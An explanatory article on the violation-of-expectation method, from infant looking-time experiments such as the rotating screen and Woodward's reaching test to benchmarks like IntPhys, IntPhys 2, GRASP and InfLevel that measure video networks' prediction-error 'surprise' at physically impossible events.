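# Testing machine learning systems for infant-like expectations about objects and agents

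## What infants expect of objects and agents, and how looking time shows it

Developmental psychologists devised the violation-of-expectation method in the 1980s to find out what infants too young to speak expect of the world. An infant watches two similar events, one that follows a rule, such as that a solid object stops when it hits another, and one that breaks it. If infants as a group look longer at the event that breaks the rule, psychologists take this as a sign that they expected the rule to hold. Machine learning researchers have since borrowed the method, showing a network the same kind of paired videos and comparing how badly it predicts each one. In both cases, researchers infer an expectation from a stronger reaction, and psychologists have argued over that inference for almost as long as they have used it.

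The method grew out of doubts about Jean Piaget's conclusions. Piaget observed that infants under eight or nine months do not search for a toy they have just watched someone hide. He concluded that they lack object permanence, the expectation that an object continues to exist while it is out of sight. But lifting a cloth and then grasping what lies beneath it takes two coordinated actions, and infants begin to string actions together only at about nine months. Their failure to search might therefore reflect a limit on action rather than on what they expect. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024), a long review of the method, recounts how T. G. R. Bower tried to avoid this problem in the 1960s and 1970s by measuring how infants' eyes track a moving object, and how other researchers then found confounds in his experiments or failed to repeat them. Researchers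 next tried measuring looking time.

### How a session runs

The infant sits in front of a small stage or a monitor, often on a parent's lap, while an observer records when the infant looks at the display and when the infant looks away. The first trials show how the objects or the agent normally behave. In a habituation procedure, the experimenter repeats these trials until the infant's looking time falls to a preset level, such as half of what it was at the start. In a familiarisation procedure, every infant gets the same number of trials. Sometimes these early trials only introduce the parts of a complicated scene. In other experiments, they give the infant the information that makes one test event unexpected. For example, an infant must first see what an agent's goal is to be surprised when it changes.

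The infant then sees two test events, one expected and one unexpected, in an order that varies between infants. A trial ends when the infant has looked away for a set time, typically two seconds, or when the trial reaches a maximum length. The result is the looking time at the unexpected event minus the looking time at the expected one.

The difference in looking time is usually small. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies with a total of 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months. The infants looked on average 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event, or 0.29 in standardised units. An effect this small supports claims about groups of infants, but hardly about any one infant. Margoni and colleagues add that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer, so a difference twice as large in one experiment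 as in another does not mean that the violation was twice as surprising.

### The rotating screen

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) established the method with an experiment reported in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*. They tested 21 infants with a mean age of five months and twelve days. A wooden screen, hinged to the floor of a stage, swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. The infants watched the screen move with nothing in its path until they habituated. The experimenters then placed a bright yellow box behind the screen, which would hide the box as it rose.

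In the possible event, the screen rose through 120 degrees, met the hidden box and came back. In the impossible event, it rotated the full 180 degrees, through the space where the box stood, and revealed the box intact on its return. The experimenters did this with a one-way mirror, switching the lights to replace the infant's view of the stage with the reflection of an identical stage that held no box. They made the same switch during habituation so that a slight flicker would not distinguish the impossible event.

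The choice of habituation event matters most here because it made the impossible event's 180-degree swing familiar and the possible event's shorter swing new. Infants who did not expect the hidden box to still exist could respond only to the screen's movement, and should have looked longer at the new swing. Instead, they looked reliably longer at the impossible event. In a control experiment, the box stood to one side, out of the screen's path, so that neither swing was impossible, and the preference for the full swing disappeared. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the result at four and a half months, and at three and a half months among infants who habituated quickly.

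Infants would be surprised by the screen only if they expected both that the box was still there and that the screen could not pass through it, so a positive result is evidence for both expectations. If the infants had looked equally at the two events, researchers could not have told which expectation they lacked.

### Permanence, continuity and solidity

Elizabeth Spelke, one of the three experimenters, did much to develop the idea that infants apply a few general principles to all objects. Baillargeon and colleagues set out the main ones in 1985. Permanence means that an object present at two moments also existed at every moment in between. Continuity means that an object moves along an unbroken path, so it cannot appear in a second place without having travelled there. Solidity means that a solid object cannot move through the space that another one occupies.

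Later experiments tested the principles in other ways. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe a 1992 study by Spelke and three colleagues in which a ball moved behind a screen towards a wall. When the screen lifted, infants looked longer if the ball was on the far side of the wall than if it had stopped on the near side. For continuity, Margoni and colleagues cite evidence that infants of only two and a half months showed surprise when an object disappeared behind one screen and came out from behind another.

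Development after that is slow and varies with the kind of event. By three and a half months, infants show surprise when a tall object disappears completely behind a short screen. They do not show surprise when it disappears inside a short container until about seven and a half months, under a short cover until about twelve months, or inside a short tube until about fourteen. Before about eleven and a half months, they do not react when an object changes colour out of view. Infants also react to some events that are physically possible. At two and a half months, they seem to expect a screen to conceal anything behind it, and they look longer when an object passing behind a screen with a low window appears in the window. Success on one test, whether by an infant or a network, therefore supports a claim about that kind of event. Tests with other arrangements are needed to support a claim about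 a general principle.

### Reaching for a goal, and taking the short way

Unlike objects, agents can act oddly without violating a physical law. A person who has picked up the same toy six times may pick up the other one next. Infants could still expect agents to pursue goals and to do so sensibly. Two experiments in the 1990s established the standard designs for studying these expectations.

In 1998, Amanda Woodward habituated infants of five to nine months to an actor who faced two toys and always reached for the same one. She then swapped the toys' positions. In one test event the actor reached along a new path to the old toy, and in the other she reached along the old path to the new toy. The infants looked significantly longer when she grasped the new toy, and their interest did not recover when she reached for the old toy in its new location (Feiman, Carey and Cushman, 2015). They had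 evidently encoded the reach by its object rather than by its path. Psychologists use the term goal attribution for treating a movement as directed at a particular object or outcome and expecting the next movement to serve the same end. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) reports that Woodward's work also showed that infants attribute goals to agents but not to inanimate objects.

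In 1995, György Gergely and three colleagues tested twelve-month-olds with an animation instead of a human actor. The infants watched a small circle jump over a barrier to join a large circle until they habituated. The experimenters then removed the barrier, and the small circle either went straight to the large one or jumped as before. Infants looked significantly longer at the jump, even though they had already been watching that movement. In a control version, the barrier was out of the circle's way during habituation, so the jump had never served a purpose, and the difference in looking time disappeared. The experimenters interpreted this to mean that infants expected the circle to take an efficient route to its goal, given any obstacles. Gergely's group later obtained similar results at nine months. Six-month-olds failed with the group's animations, but infants of about that age succeeded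 with versions that had richer depth cues, so the early failure probably had more to do with difficulty perceiving the scene than with a lack of expectations about the circle.

### Innate or learned

None of these experiments settles where the expectations come from. One view, called core knowledge, is that humans have a few ancient, specialised systems for representing objects, agents, number and space, present at birth or soon after. Stahl and Feigenson (2017) note in its favour that experimenters can sometimes observe such knowledge in newborns (*Expectancy violations promote learning in young children*).

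The other position is that infants learn what to expect from watching and handling things. Infants' expectations about screens, containers, covers and tubes appear at different ages, which fits this position well. For agents, some of the best evidence comes from giving infants practice at picking up toys, with Velcro on the toys and on the infants' mittens. Three-month-olds fail Woodward's test when they see only a hand, but Margoni and colleagues report that they pass if they have had this practice first. However, *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo et al., 2023) argues that infants can infer the goal of a reach without any experience of reaching themselves. Three-month-olds also pass without the mittens if they can see the actor from the waist up.

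Other accounts combine innate and learned knowledge. Baillargeon, for example, proposes that infants have innate principles, such as the persistence of objects, and gradually learn rules about which features matter in which kind of event.

Machine learning bears on this dispute because it can test whether ordinary video contains enough information to learn the expectation from. It does if a network that starts with no built-in notion of an object learns from such video and then passes sound tests. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) make this claim for their network in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, and present it as a challenge to the idea that core knowledge needs hardwiring. Even if they are right, the result concerns what can be learned, and infants might still be born with the expectation.

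### The case for novelty and familiarity

Infants look longer at things for many reasons. They generally prefer what is new, but often keep looking at a familiar display if they have not finished taking it in. In one experiment that Margoni and colleagues cite, infants of three and a half months preferred a familiar object after ten seconds of exposure and a new one after thirty. Either preference could explain why infants look longer at an unexpected event, even if they had no expectation about it. In the unexpected event of Woodward's test, the actor grasps a toy for the first time, so infants may look longer because the grasp is new. In the rotating-screen and jumping-circle tests, the unexpected event repeats the movement from habituation, so the rival explanation is a lingering preference for the familiar.

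Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, worked this out for the screen in a simple model. Let *L* be the general level of looking, *S* the effect of a change in the screen's swing since habituation, *B* the effect of a change in whether the box is there, and *P* the effect of impossibility. The model adds each effect where it applies and subtracts it where it does not. A negative *S* means that the infant prefers the familiar swing. After habituation to the full swing with no box, the two test events of 1985 should draw looking times of

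- impossible event: *L* − *S* + *B* + *P*
- possible event: *L* + *S* + *B* − *P*

The difference is 2*P* − 2*S*. Infants will look longer at the impossible event if impossibility surprises them, but also if they have no concept of impossibility and merely prefer the familiar swing.

The remedy was to vary the habituation event as well. For infants habituated to the short swing with the box, the same subtraction gives 2*P* + 2*S*. Adding the two differences cancels *S*, provided that *S* is the same in both groups. Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants to one of three events, tested each infant on four events, and concluded that the relation between habituation and test explained the looking times without *P*. In a second experiment, with 52 infants, those who had seen fewer familiarisation trials were more likely to prefer the familiar swing, as one would expect if they were still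 processing it.

Margoni and colleagues first cite the old control, in which the box stood to one side, out of the screen's way. If infants had looked longer because they liked the familiar swing, they should have done so just as much in this condition, and they did not. Margoni and colleagues also point to the three-and-a-half-month-olds. The preference for the impossible event appeared among infants who had habituated quickly, whereas a preference for something only partly taken in should be strongest in those who had failed to habituate. Some other experiments have no familiarisation at all. Infants of four and a half months looked longer when a hand let go of a box in midair and the box stayed there than when the hand let go of it on a platform. The difference disappeared if the hand kept hold of the box. This kind of result is the hardest for the critics to explain, since nothing earlier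 in the session could have become familiar, though a hovering box tests expectations about support, not permanence.

Another control addresses the objection to Woodward's experiment. When the second toy was absent during habituation, or hidden from the actor, infants later looked equally at the two test events. The grasp of the other toy was still new, but the actor had not shown a preference for one toy over the other. The two camps' data on the screen experiment still conflict. Baillargeon worked on the original screen experiment and co-wrote the review, which she and her colleagues describe as not theory-neutral.

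Marshall Haith's 1998 objections are broader. He argued that some low-level explanations remain however many an experimenter rules out, and that an infant who watches something odd may feel only a vague unease, without knowing what is odd. Margoni and colleagues concede part of the first point, but answer that few of the remaining explanations are plausible accounts of how infants take in a scene. Against the second, they cite a study in which infants of five and a half months looked longer when a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen without appearing in its high window. Other infants, who had first seen two tall rabbits standing beside the screen, did not look longer, presumably because two rabbits would explain why none appeared in the window. If the first group had felt only a vague unease, the second group should have felt it too and looked longer as well.

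Kunin and colleagues measured the effects of visual novelty and unexpectedness in the same data. They estimated the novelty effect as the increase in looking time from the last familiar trial to the expected test event. It was 1.7 seconds, statistically indistinguishable from the 2.1 seconds for unexpectedness. If the unexpectedness effect were only a novelty effect, the same factors should influence both, but they did not. Older infants showed a smaller effect of unexpectedness but not of novelty, and habituating infants, rather than showing them a fixed number of trials, was associated with a larger effect of novelty but not of unexpectedness. One check for publication bias suggested that imprecise studies with weak unexpectedness effects were missing from the literature, but another found no sign of this. These results are decent evidence that novelty does not explain the literature as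 a whole. Novelty could still explain the result of a single experiment, because its effect is about as large as the one experimenters are looking for. Paulus (2022) argues that psychologists should stop using the method, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it.

### From looking time to prediction error

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one to predict video, engineers hide part of a clip, such as a block of the picture or the next few frames, have the network compute what is missing, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. The videos don't need labels. The network that Garrido and colleagues study, Meta's V-JEPA, has two parts. An encoder turns video into a representation, a list of numbers that stands for the content of the clip. A predictor then computes the representation of the hidden part from that of the visible part.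 Other networks predict the missing pixels themselves. Predicting representations instead lets the encoder drop unpredictable detail, such as the exact flutter of leaves.

After training, the experimenter shows the model a test video and compares its predicted representation of the upcoming frames with the representation the encoder produces from the actual frames. The distance between the two is the prediction error, which is used in place of looking time. Researchers call this error "surprise", but the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

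Some of the worries about infants do not apply to a network with fixed weights, which does not tire and can process each video of a pair without any memory of the other. Familiarity still matters, though, because a clip may be hard to predict simply because it is unlike the training videos. The amount of motion also affects the prediction error. A ball that rolls behind a block and never comes out leaves less movement to predict, so the impossible video might yield the lower error whatever the network has learned about balls. When a ball pops into view from nowhere, the extra movement would raise the error for the impossible video even if the network had learned nothing about balls. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, also point out that testers usually average the error over the whole picture, so differences far from the violation can decide the result.

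The side-box control of 1985 can be used with networks almost unchanged. A tester can compute the network's prediction error for the full swing of the screen twice, once with the box in the screen's path and once with the box beside it. If the error is equally high both times, the network is reacting to the swing itself. Only a higher error with the box in the path is evidence that the hidden box still affects the prediction.

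## Designing matched possible and impossible events

An impossible video always differs visibly from its possible partner, such as by having an extra ball in the last frame or a little less movement. A network could react to that difference alone. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, addressed this by making videos in sets of four instead of two. Their test set, IntPhys, is the earliest of the physical-reasoning tests that *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) surveys, and several later test sets resemble it.

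### Two beginnings and two endings

The simplest IntPhys scene for object permanence starts with one or two objects standing still. A screen rises until it covers them completely, stays up for a while, and comes down to show one or two objects. Riochet and colleagues render the scene with a game engine and join each beginning to each ending:

| | Ends with one object | Ends with two objects |
|---|---|---|
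| **Starts with one object** | possible | impossible |
| **Starts with two objects** | impossible | possible |

A network cannot distinguish possible videos from impossible ones using only the first frame. If that frame shows two objects, the video could be the possible one that also ends with two or the impossible one that ends with one. The last frame alone does not help either, because each ending occurs once in a possible video and once in an impossible one. The amount of colour does not separate them either. If the objects are red and the two halves of the video are equally long, the possible video with one object throughout contains the least red, the possible video with two contains the most, and the impossible videos fall in between. A network that reacted to the amount of red would therefore rank one possible video above both impossible ones and the other below them.

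The same argument covers any score that a network builds from the two halves separately. Let *f* be the score for a beginning and *g* the score for an ending, with 1 and 2 for the number of objects. The totals are then

- possible videos: *f*(1) + *g*(1) + *f*(2) + *g*(2)
- impossible videos: *f*(1) + *g*(2) + *f*(2) + *g*(1)

Both totals contain the same four terms, so they are equal whatever *f* and *g* are. Riochet and colleagues compare these two totals within each set. A network can beat chance (50%) only if part of its score depends on the beginning and the ending together.

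Sorting all four videos correctly does not demonstrate object permanence, because a program could do it by storing the first frame and comparing it with the last, without any expectation about what was behind the screen. This shortcut is harder to use when the objects move, because the first and last frames then differ in the possible videos too. IntPhys also includes scenes with two violations that cancel out. An object is absent at the start, present in the middle and absent again at the end, or the reverse, so the number of objects at the start and end matches in all four videos. When Riochet and colleagues tested adults, a second violation made the impossible videos easier to spot if the violations happened in plain view, but not if they happened behind a screen. They suspect that the adults used the same shortcut and only compared the number of objects at the start and end.

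According to *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (2020), a later paper by Riochet and three colleagues, half of the impossible events in IntPhys happen in plain sight. An object vanishes while fully visible, for example, and a network can detect the change by comparing neighbouring frames. Success on these events shows that the network expects visible objects to persist from one moment to the next. Only the other half, where a screen hides the change, tests whether it expects objects to continue existing out of sight.

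### Variety, and training on possible events only

IntPhys has one block of videos for each of three properties: object permanence, shape constancy (a rigid object keeps its shape) and continuity. Within each block, Riochet and colleagues vary whether the violation is visible or hidden, how the objects move (three levels) and how many there are (one to three), which gives 18 scenarios. They render each scenario 200 times for the test set, with random shapes, textures, distances, paths, screen movements and camera positions, so that a network cannot succeed by using only one corner of the picture or one moment of the clip. The scenarios also help diagnose failures. For example, a network that passes with one object but fails with three probably has trouble tracking several objects at once.

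The 15,000 training videos, about 21 hours long in total, show only possible events. A network trained on labelled examples of both kinds could learn what the impossible videos tend to look like, including any quirks of how the game engine produced them. If a network has seen only possible events, its expectations have to be measured by how badly it predicts impossible ones. Infants are in much the same position, since they aren't trained on impossible events either. Every object and texture in the test also appears in the training videos, so a network trained on them should not produce a large error merely because a shape is new.

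Riochet and colleagues also supply masks that mark the pixels belonging to each object in a frame. They shuffle the mask labels from one frame to the next so that a system can't use them to identify the ball coming out from behind the screen as the one that went in. Working that out is part of the test.

### How the main test sets differ

| Test set | Videos | Images | Properties | Hiding | Camera |
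|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | 10,800 in the test set | rendered | object permanence, shape constancy, continuity | behind a screen, in half of the impossible events | fixed |
| InfLevel-lab | about 4,000 | filmed | continuity, solidity, gravity | by cups, cylinders and other covers | fixed |
| GRASP | 4,096 | rendered | eight, including object permanence, continuity and solidity | behind a screen in some tests | fixed, at varying angles |
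| IntPhys 2 | 1,416 | rendered, photorealistic | permanence, immutability, continuity, solidity | in every scene, and for longer than in the other three sets | fixed or moving |

Published video counts for IntPhys differ. Riochet and colleagues report 3,600 test videos per property, or 10,800 in total, while the 2020 paper reports 12,960 clips. IntPhys also has a small development set with public answers, for choosing a model's settings. The original paper gives its size as 360 videos per property, while Garrido and colleagues give 120.

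*Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* describes two other rendered sets, Physical Concepts and AVoE, as very similar to IntPhys in their concepts and format. Luis Piloto and colleagues made Physical Concepts, which covers five concepts. Riochet and colleagues describe what appears to be its forerunner, a DeepMind set that tests object permanence, shape constancy, continuity, solidity and containment. Judging from the sample videos, they thought its clips were less closely matched than their own.

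Arijit Dasgupta and colleagues made AVoE, and Baillargeon joined them for its successor, *A Benchmark for Modeling Violation-of-Expectation in Physical Reasoning Across Event Categories* (2021). Sorting scenes by event category lets testers check whether a network's success with one category carries over to another, which they could not do with a set that only had scenes with screens. Infants' success often does not carry over.

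*GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2023) instead tests language models that accept video, which can answer a question about a single clip. Jassim and colleagues adapted 16 experiments from the psychology literature and rendered 128 plausible and 128 implausible ten-second videos for each. The tests cover eight concepts, including gravity, support, collision and inertia as well as more commonly tested ones. Some tests count towards more than one concept because the event is ambiguous. If a ball rolls behind a screen towards a barrier and turns up on the far side, it may have passed through the barrier, which violates solidity, or jumped past it, which violates continuity. A correct answer does not show which of the two principles the model expected to hold. One inertia test was too subtle for people, who could not see that a ball had bounced off at the wrong angle, and Jassim and colleagues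 flag it so that other researchers can leave it out.

### Moving cameras and longer hiding in IntPhys 2

After Meta's V-JEPA came close to a perfect score on IntPhys, a group at the company built a harder successor, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It kept the sets of four but placed the events in realistic surroundings such as a car park, a desert and a restaurant, with shadows and changing light.

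They also extended the four-video design to solidity. A ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either changes course or carries on. Carrying on is impossible when the obstacle is there, and changing course is impossible when it is absent, because nothing deflects the ball. As in IntPhys, a system can't tell whether an event is possible from the obstacle or the ball's path alone.

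Every IntPhys 2 scene involves occlusion. In some, the camera stays still while a rotating cup, a rising sheet of fabric or a hot air balloon covers the object. In others, the object is hidden by the camera's movement, for example behind a wall and back to where it started. Bordes and colleagues thought the artificial screens in the first IntPhys had made the task harder for people. A moving camera also defeats the program that compares the frames before and after hiding, unless the camera returns to exactly the same spot.

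Hiding the object for longer requires more memory. Many video networks process only a short window of frames. V-JEPA scored best on IntPhys 2 with a window of 16 frames at six frames per second, which is less than three seconds of video. If the object stays hidden for longer than that, no window contains both its disappearance and whatever appears afterwards. Like the separate *f* and *g* above, the network can then only guess, even if it has learned that objects persist. Failures on long occlusions may therefore reflect limited memory rather than a missing expectation.

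IntPhys 2 is deliberately small because Bordes and colleagues invented each task by hand and could vary only the objects and settings automatically, so thousands more videos would mostly have repeated the same few situations. Its size makes scores on parts of the set imprecise. For example, the main part of the set has 104 videos on permanence with a fixed camera, which form 52 matched pairs of one possible and one impossible video. If the pairs are independent, a network that guesses will score between about 36% and 64% on them 19 times out of 20. The range is about 46% to 54% for all 506 pairs in the main part, and about 48% to 52% for the 1,800 pairs in one block of the IntPhys test set. Bordes and colleagues warn against reading much into the results for the smaller groups.

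### When an untrained network passes

Testers can check a test set by running it on an untrained baseline, a network with the same structure as the one under test but with random weights. This baseline has learned nothing about objects, so any score reliably above 50% must come from the videos or the scoring method.

On IntPhys, the 20 untrained networks that Garrido and colleagues tested averaged between 51% and 52% of pairs correct for each property. On GRASP, the averages for five properties lay between 54% and 58%, and for support the networks' scores had a standard deviation of more than ten points, so some untrained networks must have scored far above chance. Garrido and colleagues attribute this to spurious features in the videos, which Jassim and colleagues had designed to be judged singly rather than in pairs. Part of the excess may also arise because, for GRASP, the testers chose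 the context length that gave the best score on each property, which slightly raises the score even of random guessing. Either way, a trained network's GRASP score should be compared with that of an untrained network of the same design, not with 50%.

Even irrelevant differences between renderings can affect a network. IntPhys stores its frames uncompressed, which rules out one source of accidental differences. Bordes and colleagues compress their videos, and the clouds in their skies drift. To measure the effect of such differences, they made a debug set of five simple scenes and rendered each of the four videos in a scene three times. People would hardly notice the differences between the three versions. If a network's verdict changes from one version to another, it is responding to noise, whatever its average score.

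### Context that the network never sees

InfLevel is the main set with real footage. Luca Weihs and colleagues, again including Baillargeon, published it in 2022. Garrido and colleagues report that, apart from the event itself, the two videos in a pair differ only in their lighting. In the gravity test, someone drops an object into a cup, and it either stays there or falls through onto the table. Falling through is possible only if the cup has no bottom. The viewer cannot see the bottom during the event, so an earlier clip shows whether the cup has one. The solidity test works the same way, with a cylinder whose back may be cut away. Infants get such information during familiarisation.

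A network that processes three or four seconds at a time does not have the earlier clip as input when it predicts the event. Without that clip, a falling object looks the same whether or not the cup has a bottom, so the network cannot solve the test. Chance performance on the gravity and solidity tests therefore does not show that the network lacks expectations about those properties. The continuity test needs no earlier clip, so it is the most informative of the three for such networks. Garrido and colleagues report it as object permanence because its set-up resembles the object permanence tests in the other sets.

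They also tried to fix the other two tests by relabelling the videos as if every cup had a bottom and every cylinder an intact back. The trained networks' scores rose considerably, but so did those of the untrained ones. In the relabelled gravity test, the object lands in the cup and stays there in the possible video, but falls through and bounces on the table in the impossible one. The extra movement tends to raise any network's error for the impossible video. Movement had become a shallow correlate, a visible feature that accompanies impossibility in the test videos and can produce the right answer without any expectation about cups. The original design prevented this because the earlier clip made the same fall possible for one cup and impossible for the other.

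### Unfamiliar pictures and leaked answers

Jassim and colleagues suggest that the language models they tested may have done badly partly because rendered scenes look unlike the real videos in their training data. This makes failure hard to interpret, because a network that cannot detect a rendered ball will not react when it disappears. Success is easier to interpret, because both videos in a well-matched pair look equally unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity alone is unlikely to make a network respond differently to them. Researchers can reduce the mismatch by training on similar scenes, as IntPhys allows, by filming real ones, as Weihs and colleagues did, or by rendering more realistically. Bordes and colleagues concede that even their own scenes may not capture the complexity of real ones.

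Test material can also end up in the training data, because developers collect video and text from the internet in bulk and may pick up a public test set along with its answers. A language model could then learn which scenes are impossible without learning why. Even without the answers, leaked clips could distort the results of a network that only predicts video. If it trained on clips in which balls vanish behind screens, it would become better at predicting that balls vanish, and its score might go down rather than up.

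Bordes and colleagues deal with this by splitting their videos into three parts:

- The debug set has 60 videos of five scenes, for adjusting a model's settings.
- The main set has 1,012 videos of 253 scenes, with public answers and easy, medium and hard levels, so that researchers can study errors in detail.
- The held-out set has 344 videos of 86 scenes that resemble the hard level, with moving cameras. The answers are not public, and researchers submit their models' results to an online leaderboard.

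If a model did much better on the hard level of the main set than on the held-out set, researchers would first suspect a leak. The held-out answers are private, but the clips are public, so a network could still be trained on the videos. Riochet and colleagues had already kept the answers to the IntPhys test set private and scored submissions on a server. GRASP and InfLevel-lab do not come divided into development and test videos, so researchers often choose a model's settings using the same videos they use to report its score.

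### How people judged the same videos

To find out what a good score would be, Bordes and colleagues had people rate all 1,416 videos. Each rater first watched ten plausible videos to get used to the look of the simulation, and was told only that the objects in them behaved normally. Raters were then told that some of the remaining videos might contain errors that made objects behave implausibly. They had to watch each video to the end and rate it from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible). To prevent fatigue, no one rated more than 96 videos, and each person saw them in a random order. Three people rated each video, and the majority determined whether it counted as plausible. Bordes and colleagues do not give the cut-off between plausible and implausible, but the natural choice on a four-point scale would be between 2 and 3.

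Riochet and colleagues had used a simpler version of this procedure for the first IntPhys. Each of their 540 online participants saw eight examples of possible events and then rated 40 videos on a six-point scale. Two people rated each video.

The majority vote makes the human standard higher than a typical viewer's score. If each of three raters is independently right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). For example, if each rater is right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because people tend to misjudge the same videos.

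People also did a different task from most networks, because they judged one video at a time. Testers usually compare a network's prediction errors for the two videos of a pair, which is easier because both videos share the same setting. But each rater saw all four videos of a scene during the session, and might have remembered an earlier one when judging a later one. The raters also answered an explicit question about physics, unlike infants in a looking-time experiment. Their scores show that an attentive person can see the violations in IntPhys 2, but not how an infant would respond to the same videos.

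## Turning a model's predictions into a surprise score

Human judges rated each IntPhys 2 video from 1 to 4. A network that predicts video gives no rating, so testers calculate one from its prediction errors. They decide how many frames the network sees, how to combine the errors from different moments, and what to compare the result with. Each decision can change the score, sometimes by more than the difference between the network's score and chance.

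### From one prediction to a score for a whole video

Suppose that a tester shows the network *C* frames of a video, starting at frame *t*, and has it predict the representation of the next *M* frames. Garrido and colleagues define the surprise at *t* as

*S*(*t*) = ‖ *p*(*f*(context frames)) − *g*(future frames) ‖₁

Here *f* is the encoder and *p* is the predictor. The target encoder *g* turns the frames that actually followed into a representation. In V-JEPA, *g* is a slowly updated copy of *f*. The double bars with the small 1 mean subtracting one list of numbers from the other and adding up the sizes of the differences. If the predictor outputs (0.2, 0.9) and the target encoder outputs (0.3, 0.5), the surprise is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The same formula applies to networks that predict pixels, except that *g* does little more than pass the real pixels through.

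The tester then moves the starting point along the video, two frames at a time in Garrido and colleagues' tests, and repeats the calculation. The result is a curve of surprise over time. Some researchers use the curve directly. *LeWorldModel* (2026), for example, reports that a small network showed more surprise at frames in which an object had jumped to a random place than at the same frames of an undisturbed recording. Most test sets need one number per video, though, and there are two usual ways to get it:

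- The average surprise is the mean of *S*(*t*) over all starting points.
- The maximum surprise is the largest *S*(*t*) anywhere in the video.

For a matched pair, the tester subtracts the possible video's score from the impossible video's score. A positive difference counts as correct, and pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs the model gets right.

### Matched pairs and single videos

Pairwise scoring is much more forgiving than judging videos one at a time. Take two scenes with these invented scores:

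| Scene | Possible video | Impossible video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Cluttered | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

Both differences are positive, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. Suppose instead that the tester labels each video separately, calling it impossible if its score exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 0.42, the tester labels both impossible videos correctly but also labels the possible cluttered one impossible. With a threshold of 0.56, the tester labels both possible videos correctly but misses the impossible plain one. No threshold labels all four correctly, because the clutter adds 0.15 to the score and the violation adds only 0.03 or 0.04.

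On the object permanence videos in the IntPhys development set, V-JEPA's average surprise for possible videos was 0.560, with a standard deviation between videos of about 0.016. Impossible videos scored on average only 0.008 higher than the possible videos they were paired with. This difference is about half the size of the ordinary variation between scenes, and it shows up reliably only because subtracting scores within each pair removes that variation.

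Taking the maximum instead of the average helps with single videos. A violation may last half a second, and averaging dilutes it with seconds of ordinary footage, whereas the maximum keeps only the most surprising moment. Garrido and colleagues tried both scores on the private IntPhys test set. For V-JEPA's largest version, the error rates on object permanence were:

| Score | Matched pairs | Single videos |
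|---|---|---|
| Average surprise | 0.28% | 38.3% |
| Maximum surprise | 4.4% | 19.2% |

The single-video figure is the chance that a randomly chosen impossible video scores lower than a randomly chosen possible one from any scene. Guessing therefore gives 50%, and the measure requires no threshold. With the average, the same network on the same videos is almost perfect by one measure and not far from guessing by the other.

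The maximum also has a weakness, because possible events cause spikes too. For example, an object entering the picture is hard to predict. On IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues addressed this by computing surprise at each starting point with several context lengths and keeping the lowest value. This probably works because a longer context may already include the object's entrance.

The better measure depends on the claim being made. Infant experiments compare looking times at two matched events, so pairwise accuracy is closer to their method. A robot that had to notice something odd in its surroundings would have no matched video, so it would need a score that can be compared across scenes.

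Pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of the difference. Xu and Cai show a pair that a small V-JEPA model got right by 0.0007, which counts as much as a pair with a difference a hundred times larger. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, plotted several networks' surprise curves for two pairs from IntPhys 2. The possible and impossible curves were very similar in both pairs, including the one that every network had got right, and Su and colleagues concluded that accuracy based on average surprise is highly sensitive to noise. Reporting the average difference and its spread, as Garrido and colleagues do, makes it easier to see whether a score depends on such small differences.

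### Settings that change the result

Before computing surprise, the tester chooses a window (the number of frames the network processes at once), a frame rate, and how much of the window serves as context. The window length divided by the frame rate gives the network's memory in seconds. Garrido and colleagues gave V-JEPA 16 frames at 7.5 per second on IntPhys, or about 2.1 seconds. On GRASP they used 16 frames at 5 per second (3.2 seconds), and on InfLevel-lab 32 frames at 6 per second (5.3 seconds). A lower frame rate lengthens the memory, but objects then move further between frames, so their motion is harder to follow.

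Context length involves a similar trade-off. With a 16-frame window and two frames of context, the network must predict the next 14. Garrido and colleagues found that short contexts usually worked better than long ones. They suggest that a network can keep predicting a red ball it has just seen, even over many frames, but may fail to bring the ball back if it was visible only at the start of a long context and then hidden. On IntPhys 2, however, Bordes and colleagues got V-JEPA's best result by having it predict only two frames at a time, so the best setting may depend on the test set.

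A long context can also leave the impossible event unscored. If the first 40 frames of every window serve as context, the network never predicts the first 40 frames of the video, which may contain the event. Bordes and colleagues instead start with a context of one frame and let it grow to full length, so that the network predicts every frame except the first. To check whether this procedure caused the low scores on IntPhys 2, they ran two networks both ways. With the growing context, V-JEPA's score rose from 53.0% to 53.8%, and the score of VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, fell from 54.9% to 53.8%.

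The choice of what to compare can matter far more. Cosmos, a video generator, predicts compressed codes that a decoder can turn into pixels, so a tester can measure its error in either form. On IntPhys, Bordes and colleagues found that Cosmos performed at chance when they compared pixels and scored about 85% when they compared the codes. A tester who had compared only pixels would have concluded that Cosmos had no relevant expectations.

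### Reporting the best of many runs

Because there are so many settings, testers tend to try several and report the best. Garrido and colleagues searched combinations of three frame rates, two window lengths and five context lengths, and reported each property's score at the context length that gave the highest accuracy. They justify this mainly by saying that they wanted to know whether a network has the necessary information at all, but they acknowledge that infants aren't told which property an experiment is testing. When they used one context length for all properties and test sets, V-JEPA's scores fell only slightly.

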